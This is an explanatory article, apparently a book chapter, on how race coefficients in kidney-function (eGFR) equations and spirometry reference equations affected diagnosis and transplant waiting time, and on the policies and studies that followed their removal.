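Creatinine is an imperfect measure of kidney function. In *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*, Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware (2023) explain that older laboratory methods gave readings that were too high because they also reacted to other substances in the blood. This led researchers to recalibrate the main equation in 2006. Muscle mass and diet also affect creatinine levels, and the antibiotic trimethoprim raises them without affecting filtration.

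The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for American waiting lists. Howell (2023), in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, gives the rule for adults. Waiting time starts on the earliest of these dates:

- the day the patient registers, if GFR is already 20 or below
- the day after registration on which GFR reaches 20 or below
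- the day the patient began regular dialysis, in which a machine cleans the blood

Candidates who have waited longer get higher priority for kidneys from deceased donors. Time on dialysis counts toward the wait even if it began before registration, but time with a low eGFR before registration does not. The average wait is three to five years, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test*.

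Under this rule, an error in estimated kidney function has a more lasting effect than an error in an oximeter reading, which the next reading replaces. If a patient's waiting time starts late, later tests do not make the start date earlier, however accurate they are. Dialysis limits the loss because waiting time then starts regardless of eGFR.

Patients who are tested more often are also likely to qualify sooner, since one reading at or below 20 is enough. Suppose a registered patient's eGFR is really 21.5 and the readings vary around it with a standard deviation of 1.3. A single test has a 12% chance of starting the patient's waiting time, and the chance that at least one of four independent tests does so is 41%. A patient who rarely sees a doctor will therefore qualify later, on average, than one with the same kidney function who is tested often.

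### The equations and a worked case

Both of the main equations come from a research group called the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration (CKD-EPI). *Impact of Different Glomerular Filtration Rate Equations on Metformin Eligibility* (2026) prints them in full. Both start from the same product:

eGFR = constant × (creatinine ÷ κ)^exponent × (yearly factor)^age

Creatinine is measured in milligrams per decilitre, and κ is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. Both equations then multiply the result by a factor for women, and the 2009 equation applies a second factor for Black patients.

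| Part of the equation | 2009 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 141 | 142 |
| Exponent if creatinine is above κ | −1.209 | −1.200 |
| Exponent if creatinine is below κ, women | −0.329 | −0.241 |
| Exponent if creatinine is below κ, men | −0.411 | −0.302 |
| Yearly factor for age | 0.993 | 0.9938 |
| Factor for women | 1.018 | 1.012 |
| Factor for Black patients | 1.159 | none |

For anyone near the transplant limit, creatinine is far above κ, so only the first of the exponents matters.

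For a 50-year-old Black man with a creatinine of 3.7, the creatinine term is (3.7/0.9)^−1.209, or 0.181, and the age term is 0.993^50, or 0.704. Multiplying 141 by both terms gives 18.0, and the race coefficient raises this to 20.8.

| Equation | eGFR at creatinine 3.7 | Creatinine at which eGFR reaches 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 with race coefficient | 20.8 | 3.83 |
| 2009 without race coefficient | 18.0 | 3.39 |
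| 2021 | 19.1 | 3.56 |

Under the 2009 equation, this man does not qualify, but a non-Black man with identical results does. Under the 2021 equation, both qualify. The creatinine level needed to qualify at this age fell from about 3.8 to about 3.6 for Black men and rose from about 3.4 to about 3.6 for non-Black men. A non-Black man of 50 with a creatinine of 3.5 had an eGFR of 19.2 under the 2009 equation and has 20.4 under the 2021 equation, so he now has to wait until his kidneys get worse.

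The delay is longer when the kidneys fail slowly, as it was for covid-19 patients whose oxygen fell slowly. When the new equation gives this Black man an eGFR of exactly 20, the old one gives 21.8. If his eGFR falls by 2 points a year, he qualifies 11 months later under the old equation. If it falls by 1 point a year, he qualifies nearly two years later.

### Where the race coefficient came from

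The coefficient began as a statistical adjustment in a 1999 equation for estimating GFR, built with data from 1,628 patients in the Modification of Diet in Renal Disease (MDRD) study, a trial of low-protein diets. Black patients in the study had higher creatinine than White patients of the same age, sex and measured GFR. A national health survey had also found higher creatinine in Black Americans. The simplified MDRD equation therefore multiplied the result by 1.21 for Black patients.

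Only about 12% of the MDRD patients were Black. Mohottige and colleagues report that study staff assigned ethnicity, probably by skin colour. The explanation in the 1999 paper was that Black people have more muscle on average, but the studies it cited used convenience samples and lacked validated ways to measure muscle.

The 2009 equation used data from a larger group of 8,254 people in ten studies, and about a third of these people were Black. On average, Black participants had a measured GFR 15.9% higher than others with the same creatinine, age and sex, which gave the coefficient of 1.159. Most of the Black participants came from one trial, the African American Study of Hypertension and Kidney Disease. That trial had no patients with diabetes, a leading cause of kidney failure, and nearly half its participants earned less than $15,000 a year.

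The difference in creatinine was real in these data, but nobody had established its cause, and it did not hold everywhere. Mohottige and colleagues cite studies in South Africa and Ghana in which the equations performed poorly, and two groups of Europeans with African ancestry in whom the coefficient considerably overestimated kidney function. If all Black people shared the cause, the coefficient should have worked for these groups too.

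### How long the coefficient delayed eligibility

In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) estimated the delay for 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease. The patients had joined a long-running American study between 2003 and 2008 and had creatinine tests every year. The researchers calculated each result with and without the coefficient and recorded when each version first fell below 20.

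Of the 1,616 people whose eGFR started at 20 or above, 462 reached the limit with the coefficient and 589 without it. The median time to reach it was 13.9 years with the coefficient and 12.0 years without. The 1.9-year difference is uncertain because testing was annual, so dates could move only in steps of about a year, and because both medians fall near the end of the study, when few participants remained. The effect was clearest in people whose eGFR started below 30, who reached the limit at a rate of 22 per 100 person-years with the coefficient and 41 without.

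The comparison also uses the 2009 equation without its race coefficient, not the 2021 equation that replaced it. In the worked case, the 2021 equation undoes only about 60% of the coefficient's effect.

Zelnick and colleagues also had direct measurements of GFR from iothalamate. In the group with a measured GFR of 20 to 25, just above the transplant limit, the estimate was 5.1 points too high with the coefficient and 1.3 points too high without it, though the smaller error could be due to chance. In the group at 40 to 45, the estimate was almost exactly right with the coefficient and 5.9 points too low without it. Some of this pattern comes from grouping people by a measurement that is also noisy, because the lowest group then includes people whose measured value happened to come out low. Even so, the coefficient harmed accuracy more near the transplant limit than at higher levels of kidney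 function.

None of the estimates tracked measured function well. In the group at 20 to 25, estimates without the coefficient had a standard deviation of 3.5 points, about as large as the 3.8 points the coefficient added, and that standard deviation excludes lasting differences between people. The study's correlations with measured GFR are harder to use. Zelnick and colleagues report 0.75 without the coefficient, 0.61 with it and 0.03 for an estimate from cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Everyone in the study was Black, so the coefficient multiplied every estimate by 1.159, which cannot change an ordinary correlation. The 0.03 for cystatin C also fits badly with the study's own averages, which rise steadily from 24 to 47 as measured GFR rises.

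### Taking race out

In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a joint task force on race in kidney testing. It compared 26 ways of estimating GFR and heard from patients and specialists. Critics of the race coefficient argued that race is a social category, that studies recorded it inconsistently, and that a yes-or-no term has no sensible value for a person of mixed ancestry. They also pointed out that the coefficient made kidneys look healthier in the group with the highest rate of kidney failure. In September 2021 the task force recommended that American laboratories adopt a new equation immediately.

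Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021), in *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race*, built the new equation by fitting the 2009 data again without race. They tested the old and new equations on 4,050 other people whose GFR had been measured. The table gives the median error in points.

| Creatinine equation | Black participants | Non-Black participants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
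| 2009 with race coefficient | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 without race coefficient | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| 2021 | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

The 2021 equation therefore has a larger gap in error between the groups than the equation it replaced, in the opposite direction. As with the oximeters, a formula that doesn't distinguish between two groups gives a weighted average of their values. Black participants made up 31.5% of the data, so that average would be about 5% above the old result for non-Black people and 10% below the old result for Black people. In the worked case, the actual changes are a 6% rise for non-Black people and an 8% fall for Black people. Inker and colleagues varied the share of Black participants from 0 to 100% and found that this moved the error from one group to the other without changing the gap.

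The reference values are also uncertain, because laboratories measure GFR with different tracers and methods. When Inker and colleagues adjusted for this, the 2009 equation's estimates became unbiased for Black participants and too low for everyone else, but the gap between the groups stayed the same. The studies therefore provide stronger evidence for the size of the gap than for which group has the correct values.

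Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the change was a mistake because the old equation led to the same treatment recommendations for Black and non-Black people with the same measured GFR. The 3.2-point gap partly supports this as an average over all levels of kidney function. But the average GFR in the validation data was 76, and in Zelnick's cohort the coefficient made Black patients' estimates about 5 points too high near a GFR of 20. For transplant listing, both accuracy and the objection to using race favored removing the coefficient. At higher levels of function the two conflicted, and the task force accepted somewhat larger errors in order to have a single formula that does not require a patient's race.

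The 2021 equation may still slightly overestimate Black patients' kidney function at the transplant limit. For someone aged about 50, its result is about 6% higher than that of the 2009 equation without the coefficient. Applied to Zelnick's group at 20 to 25, it would overestimate kidney function by roughly 3 points.

According to *CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in diabetes, the European federation for laboratory medicine instead kept the 2009 equation and dropped the values for Black patients, because the 2021 version is less accurate for non-Black people. The man in the worked case would therefore have an eGFR of 18.0 in a laboratory that follows this advice and 19.1 in an American one.

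### One result, several decisions

Doctors use the same eGFR to diagnose and stage kidney disease, choose drugs and doses, refer patients to specialists and predict kidney failure. Changing the equation therefore changes all of these decisions, and not always to the patient's advantage.

The clearest conflict occurs at an eGFR of 20, the threshold for joining the waiting list. In *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease*, Shrestha, Haq and colleagues (2024) explain that doctors can start SGLT2 inhibitors, drugs that protect the kidneys and heart, at an eGFR of 20 or more. Patients already taking them can continue below that level. A patient whose eGFR falls below 20 therefore meets the threshold for the list but can no longer start these drugs. A similar conflict arises at 30, where doctors generally stop metformin, the standard diabetes drug, but start to discuss transplants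 and dialysis.

| Black man of 50 | 2009 with coefficient | 2021 | What he gains | What he loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 2.6 | 31.9 | 29.1 | Stage 4 diagnosis, earlier planning for a transplant | Metformin |
| Creatinine 3.7 | 20.8 | 19.1 | Transplant waiting time | Starting an SGLT2 inhibitor |

People who wanted to keep the coefficient raised this problem during the task force's work, fearing that lower estimates would lead doctors to give Black patients too little chemotherapy, deny them metformin and exclude them from clinical trials. These concerns are reasonable wherever the new estimate is too low. Where the old estimate was too high, patients risked getting too much of a drug, because drugs cleared by the kidneys can build up when the dose assumes better kidney function than the patient has.

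Another worry was that a lower eGFR could disqualify healthy Black people from donating a kidney to a relative, leaving fewer kidneys for Black patients. Bellini, Nozdrin and colleagues (2022), in *Eliminating Race From eGFR Calculations*, reject this objection because most if not all centers assess donors with more reliable tests, such as 24-hour urine collection. The concern would still apply to anyone who gave up after a first estimate and never had those tests.

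Shrestha and colleagues cite a projection that the 2021 equation will give more than 400,000 Black adults a new diagnosis of chronic kidney disease and move more than 500,000 to a more advanced stage. Williams cites a projection that 5.51 million non-Black adults will lose the diagnosis. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List, Palevsky and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Veterans Health Administration, which switched all its laboratories to the 2021 equation by April 2022, found no change in its total number of patients with kidney disease but more Black veterans in stages 3 and 4.

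### What cystatin C adds

Cystatin C is a protein that the kidneys filter from the blood. Its level depends less on muscle and diet than creatinine's does, and the CKD-EPI equation that uses it alone has never included race. Inflammation, steroid drugs and rapid cell turnover also affect its level and cause errors in the estimate. Used alone, cystatin C is no more accurate than creatinine. In Zelnick's cohort, the cystatin C equation overestimated GFR by 5.6 points on average, more than the creatinine equation with the race coefficient did. Patients did not reach an estimated GFR of 20 any sooner with the cystatin C equation.

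Cystatin C helps most in combination with creatinine. The equations multiply powers of the two substances' levels, so the exponents determine how much each measurement error changes the estimate. The exponent on high creatinine is −0.601 in the 2012 combined equation, about half the −1.209 in the 2009 equation. A creatinine value 10% too high therefore lowers the estimate by 6% instead of 11%. Halving the exponent should also reduce the race coefficient from 1.159 to about 1.08, which matches the fitted value in the combined equation.

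Inker and colleagues found that the new combined equation, which leaves out race, had a smaller gap between Black and non-Black participants than the new creatinine equation. More than 90% of its estimates were within 30% of the measured value, compared with 85% to 90% for creatinine alone. That standard is loose, since any estimate from 14 to 26 meets it for a patient with a true GFR of 20. The combined equation still placed 29% to 33% of people in the wrong stage of kidney disease.

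The task force recommended wider use of cystatin C, especially when doctors doubt the creatinine result. Ordering it only in those cases may miss the people who need it, because doctors have no reason to doubt an eGFR that is well above a limit.

### Giving waiting time back

The OPTN banned race-based estimates from July 27, 2022. This helped future candidates, but people already on the list still had their start dates from the old equation. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, the OPTN's original proposal for a correction, only encouraged transplant programs to take part, but the final version required them to. The board approved it unanimously in December 2022 and it took effect on January 5, 2023, according to *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* from UNOS,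 which ran the waiting list for the OPTN.

Every program had a year to notify its candidates, search the records of its Black candidates, request the extra time and confirm that it had finished. Staff looked for the oldest test at which the eGFR was above 20 when calculated with the race coefficient and 20 or below when calculated without race. The date of that test became the new start of the patient's waiting time. For a patient named Evans, the start moved from April 2019 to 2015, according to Good Morning America.

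This kind of correction is possible because the error was in the arithmetic. Anyone can recalculate the eGFR from the creatinine result with a different equation, and dividing an old eGFR that includes the coefficient by 1.159 removes it. Both methods require a record of the original value and its date. A stored oximeter reading cannot be corrected this way because the size of the error in any individual reading is unknown.

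The correction also credits more waiting time than the ordinary rule, which does not count time with a low eGFR before registration. It treats patients as if they had joined the list as soon as their estimate allowed, which many people of any race do not do. This probably explains why the added time was often longer than the delay the coefficient directly caused. Many Black candidates had started accruing waiting time only at dialysis, long after even the old eGFR had reached 20.

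The work began slowly. Howell reports that programs completed 6,103 changes in the first six months, with a median change of 1.7 years. Another 338 requests were incomplete, for reasons such as missing dates or laboratory values. Only 12 of 232 programs had confirmed that they were finished.

Khazanchi and colleagues published the main national evaluation in JAMA Internal Medicine in March 2026. HealthDay (2026) reports that the study covered 181,314 transplant candidates, 31.1% of them Black, and that by June 2025, 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time and 7,484 of those had received a kidney. The median award was again 1.7 years, but the total was 51,061 years, a mean of 2.4 years, so a minority received much longer awards.

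### The candidates it missed

Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any added waiting time, which surprised Khazanchi, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. A separate national analysis by Schold, described by CU Anschutz, found a similar share, 32%, of Black candidates' listings. Dividing 21,119 by the number of Black candidates in Khazanchi's study gives about 37%, so the published figures must count candidates in different ways. Some of the others were not entitled to added time because they learned they had kidney disease only when their kidneys failed, and so had no earlier test to correct. Others may have qualified years earlier without anyone finding the proof.

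*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports on Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, the largest transplant center in Illinois, where UNOS had identified 274 Black candidates for review.

| Outcome | Candidates | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Received waiting time | 109 | 40% |
| No qualifying laboratory records | 104 | 38% |
| Already had a transplant | 26 | 9% |
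| No longer on the list | 26 | 9% |
| Had died | 9 | 3% |

The 109 successful candidates gained an average of 2.7 years, with a median of 1.7 years and a range from one month to 21 years. Studies at other single centers found success rates of 26% and 54%.

A patient may have qualified even if the transplant center has no record of it. Kidney patients have blood tests in emergency departments, doctors' offices and private laboratories, and the center may not be able to see those results. Candidates who gained waiting time were more likely to have proof from the test that had put them on the list. Those who gained none more often had only tests from dialysis, when their waiting time had already begun. Khazanchi suggests that some centers also had more staff to search old records. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* lists differences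 between centers among the remaining questions.

The correction reached only some of the patients the coefficient had affected, because they had to be still on the list and have the paperwork. The need for paperwork favors patients who had regular care before their kidneys failed. Obayemi and colleagues propose staff to help patients request old results, and a requirement that centers document their search. A system that stores each value with its source and inputs would make much of that work unnecessary.

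Restoring waiting time can also be the wrong remedy. A better place on the list does not undo years of dialysis, and it came too late for people who had died or become too ill for surgery. The correction applied only to people on the list, so it missed some Black patients who never joined because no doctor referred them while their eGFR looked safe. It also does not address the effects of other decisions based on the same estimates, such as a late diagnosis or a wrong drug dose.

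### Transplants since the correction

Khazanchi and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which fits the trend in monthly transplant rates before a policy, then estimates any jump when the policy begins and any change in trend afterwards. The rate jumped by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates, while the change among all other candidates was 0.6 per 1,000, which could be chance.

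Another event at about the same time could have caused the jump, but a secondary analysis makes this less likely. HCPLive, a medical news site, reports that transplants from deceased donors increased, while those from living donors did not change significantly. We would expect this pattern if the extra waiting time caused the increase, because waiting time gives priority only for deceased donors' kidneys.

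It is less clear whether other patients lost out. If the supply of kidneys were fixed, each extra transplant for a Black candidate would mean one fewer for someone else. On the study's population shares, a gain of 5.3 per 1,000 for Black candidates would then mean a loss of about 2.4 per 1,000 for other candidates. The study found no such drop, but the total number of transplants rose during the period, which would have softened any loss. In a commentary on the study, Ebony Boulware of Wake Forest University took the result as a sign that better care for Black patients had not harmed others.

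*2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the ban on race-based estimates with the two years after it, a period that includes the return of waiting time. The share of new Black candidates who joined the list before dialysis rose from 25.4% to 28.6%. Among Black transplant recipients, the share who received a kidney before needing dialysis rose from 11.5% to 15.0%. Both changes are consistent with it becoming easier for Black patients to qualify at the eGFR threshold of 20.

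Other figures in Li's report are weaker evidence for the policy, because they improved for nearly everyone. The chance of a deceased donor transplant within a year of joining the list changed as follows:

| Group | Joined in the year before the ban | Joined in the year after |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| White | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% |

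Asian candidates, who received nothing from either policy, gained as much as Black candidates. Li notes that death rates on the waiting list also fell in every group, including by 17% for Black candidates and 19% for White candidates.

The transplant rate for Black candidates rose all at once, then declined by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, which would remove more than half of the initial gain in about two and a half years. The rate for other candidates declined at the same pace, so the relative improvement for Black candidates seems to have lasted through June 2025. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund describes the policy as the repayment of a historical debt and says the harder problem now is getting patients onto the list. Some Black patients who joined after the 2023 review may have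 old results that entitle them to waiting time, and Khazanchi advises them to ask.

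## Spirometry and the choice of reference values

Lung specialists also used race in their calculations, and in 2023 the American Thoracic Society (ATS), a professional body for lung medicine, advised them to stop. In the basic breathing test, a spirometer measures the volume of air a person blows out, and a technician can check the device by pushing a known volume through it. Unlike the problems with oximeters and kidney tests, the dispute is about which healthy people to compare the result with.

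### From a breath to a category

The patient breathes in as deeply as possible, then blows out as hard and for as long as possible. The total volume blown out is the forced vital capacity (FVC), and the part that comes out in the first second is the FEV1. If FEV1 is low compared with FVC, air is leaving the lungs slowly. Doctors call this obstruction, and it occurs in asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). If the ratio is normal but FVC is low, the lungs may be small or stiff, and doctors suspect restriction. They confirm it by measuring total lung capacity, which includes the air left in the lungs after a full breath out.

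A volume in liters means little without knowing the patient's size and age. A reference equation therefore predicts what a healthy person of the same age, sex and height would blow out, and the older equations also used race. The chain is:

measured volume → comparison with the prediction → percentage or z-score → category → decision

Percent of predicted is the measured volume divided by the volume a reference equation predicts. If a patient's forced vital capacity (FVC) is 3.0 liters, an equation that predicts 4.0 liters gives 75% of predicted, and one that predicts 3.5 liters gives 86%. Doctors have traditionally treated 80% as the bottom of the normal range, so the same measurement is abnormal by the first equation and normal by the second.

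The z-score also takes into account how much healthy people vary:

z = (measured − predicted) ÷ standard deviation among healthy people

The actual equations add a correction for skew. Guidelines set the lower limit of normal at a z-score of −1.645, so by definition 5% of the healthy reference group fall below it. Scores from there down to −2.5 are mildly abnormal, those from −2.5 to −4 moderately abnormal, and those below −4 severely abnormal.

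*Race and Ethnicity in Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*, the official ATS statement (Bhakta, Bime and colleagues, 2023), gives the example of a 40-year-old man who is 6 feet tall and has an FEV1 of 3.50 liters. The equation for White people predicts 4.50 liters, with a lower limit of 3.56. The equation for African Americans predicts 3.84 liters, with a lower limit of 2.95. His FEV1 is 78% of predicted by the first equation and 91% by the second, with z-scores of about −1.75 and −0.63.

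A wrong prediction has little effect on some uses of the test. If the man's FEV1 falls from 3.50 to 3.15 liters in a year, he has lost 10% whichever equation his laboratory uses. The ratio of FEV1 to FVC is also fairly reliable, because race changes both predictions by nearly the same proportion and most of the difference cancels. The choice of equation therefore matters most for detecting restriction and grading the severity of disease.

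### Separate equations, then a single one

In the 1850s Samuel Cartwright, a proslavery physician in the American South, used a spirometer to claim that Black people had a 20% "deficiency" in lung capacity. More than a century later, regulators adjusted for race to help Black applicants get jobs. Cotton mills had to test their workers' lungs, and in the 1970s some Black applicants could not get jobs because their lung volumes fell short of a standard based on White people. *Effect of Race and Ethnicity on Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* (Marciniuk, Becker and colleagues, 2023) reports that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration therefore told employers to multiply the predicted value by 0.85 for Black applicants. According to Bhakta and colleagues, the agency acknowledged other data that suggested a difference of only 8%.

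The 2012 equations of the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international research network, replaced such fixed factors with separate curves for four groups. They used results from 74,187 people in 33 countries who had never smoked and reported no respiratory symptoms. Of these, 57,395 were White, 8,255 Southeast Asian, 4,992 Northeast Asian and 3,545 African American. A fifth set of equations, "Other", averaged the four.

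GLI Global, published in 2022, is based on data from the same people but does not use the patient's race to predict lung volumes. White people make up 77% of the sample, so an unweighted fit would mostly describe them. The developers therefore weighted the results so that the four groups count equally, which gives a Black participant's result about 16 times the weight of a White participant's. The equation predicts lower volumes than the one for White people and higher volumes than the one for Black people. Boas, Tan and Ren (2025), in *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024*, point out that "race neutral" describes only how a laboratory uses the equation, since the developers still used race to build it.

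The ATS recommended in 2023 that laboratories use an average equation such as GLI Global, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed the statement. Of the 33 workshop participants, 30 agreed. One of the other three believed that populations inherit different body proportions and that patients should be compared with people of their own group. Another worried about losing precision, and the third objected to any use of race in developing GLI Global. Bhakta and colleagues urged caution because nobody had yet counted the people whose results would cross a threshold.

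Many specialists accept the change. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, a survey of 66 American pulmonologists, 64% preferred race-neutral equations and 9% preferred race-specific ones.

### Patients who change category

*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023) applied both sets of equations to the first full lung test of 8,431 patients at one academic hospital.

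| Finding | Black patients, 2012 equations | Black patients, GLI Global | White patients, 2012 equations | White patients, GLI Global |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restriction | 26.8% | 37.5% | 22.6% | 18.0% |
| Nonspecific impairment | 3.2% | 6.5% | 8.7% | 4.0% |
| Obstruction | 19.9% | 19.5% | 23.9% | 25.1% |

Restriction became 40% more common among Black patients, while obstruction hardly changed among Black or White patients. The diagnosis or its severity changed for 30% of Black patients and 24% of White patients, although their lungs had not changed.

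The average z-score for FVC fell by 0.46 in Black patients and rose by 0.42 in White patients. If 5% of healthy people in each group fall below the limit under their own group's equation, these small shifts raise the share to about 12% for Black people and cut it to about 2% for White people.

Moffett and colleagues counted a patient as restricted only if total lung capacity was low too, but the reference equation for total lung capacity comes from White people only. If healthy Black people do have somewhat smaller lungs, they can fail both tests for that reason. The 291 Black patients with newly found restriction may therefore include healthy people, and the total lung capacity results can't show how many. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*, a study of a safety-net hospital's patients, notes that researchers have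 paid little attention to this problem.

Doctors grade the severity of COPD by FEV1 as a percentage of the predicted value. *Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* (Non, Bailey and colleagues, 2023) compared several prediction equations in two groups of current and former smokers. Race-neutral equations moved up to 19% of the Black participants, mostly those with mild disease, into a more severe class.

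The shift is large in the general population too. *Research race-specific reference values and lung function impairment, breathlessness and prognosis* reports how many people in a national US health survey had an FEV1 below the lower limit of normal under three of the 2012 GLI equations:

| Equation used | White people | Black people |
|---|---|---|
| White | 8.5% | 36.9% |
| Other (average) | 5.1% | 21.3% |
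| Black | 2.4% | 9.3% |

When each group has its own equation, about 9% of people in each are classed as impaired. With the average equation, impairment is four times as common among Black people. The same breathing tests suggest equal lung health with the first method and a large racial disparity with the second.

Children's results change in the same direction. *Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* (Chang, Burkle and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,533 children. Among Black children with asthma or its symptoms, two to four times as many had reduced lung function under the race-neutral equation as under race-specific ones. These children had signs of illness apart from the breathing test, so the higher count is more likely to be an improvement for them.

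*Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations*, a more skeptical study, discusses the results of the largest comparison, which covers nearly 370,000 people. That comparison projects that using GLI Global in the United States would change the finding of obstruction or other impairment for 12.5 million people. Findings of impairment without obstruction would rise by 141% among Black people, or 2.3 million cases, and fall by 69% among White people, or 5.4 million cases.

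### Tests against symptoms, scans and deaths

Counting the patients whose label changes does not show which label is right, so researchers have compared the equations with outcomes that do not depend on a reference value, such as breathlessness, damage visible on a CT scan, and death.

Non and colleagues defined an abnormal scan by the amount of emphysema (destroyed lung tissue), trapped air or thickened airway walls. In all three kinds of statistical model they tried, FEV1 as a percentage of predicted explained these findings and breathlessness no better when the predicted value took race into account. The race-neutral values may have fitted breathlessness slightly better.

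The national comparison found the same for more outcomes, judged by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a new diagnosis of COPD within ten years, the area was 0.786 with the 2012 equations and 0.792 with GLI Global. For death from any cause within ten years, it was 0.620 with both. Across all outcomes, the differences ranged from −0.008 to 0.011.

These ties are weaker evidence than they appear, because the area under the curve depends only on how people rank. Within one racial group, switching equations multiplies nearly everybody's predicted value by a similar factor, so the order hardly changes. The equations do differ at a fixed cutoff. Among Black participants, GLI Global flagged more of the people who had a given outcome and more of those who did not. Among White and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both. So the comparison supports dropping race,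 since race adds nothing to the ranking, but it does not show where the cutoff should be.

Survival data alone don't show that a single equation is better. Bhakta and colleagues describe four studies in which Black and White people with the same percentage of predicted lung function had more similar survival when the researchers used one equation for both. With race-specific equations, Black people died sooner at the same percentage, which could mean the equations made their lungs look too healthy. But Bhakta and colleagues point out that lung disease accounts for little of the difference in death rates between Black and White Americans, so any score that gives Black people lower values will match those death rates better, whether or not it describes their lungs correctly.

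In *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reasoned that if the patients whom GLI Global newly labels abnormal are really ill, their lung function should decline faster. They followed patients at Massachusetts General Hospital who had at least two spirometry tests and measured the yearly change in liters, which does not depend on reference values.

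| FEV1 at the first test | Black patients, yearly change | White patients, yearly change |
|---|---|---|
| Normal by both equations | −1.59% | −1.97% |
| Label changed with GLI Global | −2.06% (normal to abnormal) | −1.82% (abnormal to normal) |
| Abnormal by both | −1.89% | −2.45% |

As supporters of GLI Global would expect, Black patients newly labelled abnormal declined about as fast as those already labelled abnormal, and White patients who lost the label declined about as slowly as healthy ones. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new labels are accurate, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only 110 Black patients changed from normal to abnormal, and the margin of error on their decline (−3.47% to −0.64%) includes the rates of both comparison groups.

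FVC did not follow the pattern. Black patients whose FVC became abnormal declined at about the same rate as those whose FVC stayed normal. Among White patients, those whose FVC was abnormal by both equations declined slowest. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died and dropped out of the data. If so, the rate of decline is an unreliable sign of disease for FVC, which is the measure that matters for restriction.

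### Why nobody can calculate the bias

Researchers can check an oximeter against arterial blood and, less perfectly, a kidney estimate against a tracer test. A lung reference equation predicts the volume a person would have if healthy, which no instrument can measure in someone who may be ill. Researchers can measure healthy people, but they must first decide whether "healthy" means free of symptoms or free of anything that has held back lung growth since before birth.

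Everyone agrees that healthy Black volunteers blow out less air on average than White volunteers of the same age, sex and height. They disagree about how much of the gap comes from harm, such as polluted air, premature birth or poor nutrition, and how much is harmless variation in body shape. The national survey data show what depends on the answer. For its Black participants, the average predicted FEV1 was 3.0 liters by the Black equation, 3.2 by the average one and 3.5 by the White one. If harm explains a share h of the half-liter gap, then:

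healthy FEV1 = 3.0 + 0.5 × h

| Share of the gap due to harm | Healthy FEV1 | Error of Black equation | Error of average equation | Error of White equation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 liters | 0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| 40% | 3.2 liters | −0.2 | 0 | +0.3 |
| 100% | 3.5 liters | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0 |

If the error is positive, the equation predicts too high a lung function and labels healthy people as ill; if it is negative, the equation predicts too low a value and misses disease. Each of the three equations is correct for one value of h. The average equation is in the middle because of the weights its developers chose, not because of any estimate of h. The table is also based on the assumption that the White equation describes people with unharmed lungs, which is doubtful because White volunteers breathe polluted air too.

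Several research teams have tried to estimate how much of the gap in lung function between racial and ethnic groups is due to social factors. Marciniuk and colleagues found seven studies of at least 300 people that took social circumstances into account. All seven found differences between racial or ethnic groups, and social factors and body proportions explained only part of the gap. In American data, sitting height, a stand-in for chest size, explained more of the gap than income and education did. Among about 1,900 London schoolchildren, the gap remained after researchers adjusted for both chest size and family wealth. Bhakta and colleagues cite a review that attributes between 2% and 43% of the gap in FEV1 between Black and White people to socioeconomic factors.

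Taken at face value, that range puts the healthy FEV1 in the example between 3.0 and 3.2 liters, so the true value would lie between the results of the Black equation and the average one. The range is probably too low, because income and education are crude measures of what a child's lungs went through. A later analysis of the American data also found that the rules for choosing "healthy" volunteers had excluded people unevenly by race and education, which could make social factors look less important than they are. Trunk length may be inherited, but poor conditions in childhood can also stunt the chest, and an equation that adjusts for chest size would then treat the damage as normal.

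Wallbanks (2026), in *Reply to Cooper and Stanojevic*, opposes a single reference. He accepts that the history of race in lung testing is racist, but argues that ancestry is linked to real differences in body proportions. His main concern is that a single reference will miss disease, because combining different populations widens the range of normal results, which was already as much as 2 liters at some ages. White patients' results also rise under GLI Global, so some with early lung scarring will now appear normal. He adds that the developers of the 2012 equations left out data from Oman, Iran and Pakistan because they differed too much from the rest, and asks why mixing dissimilar groups has since become acceptable.

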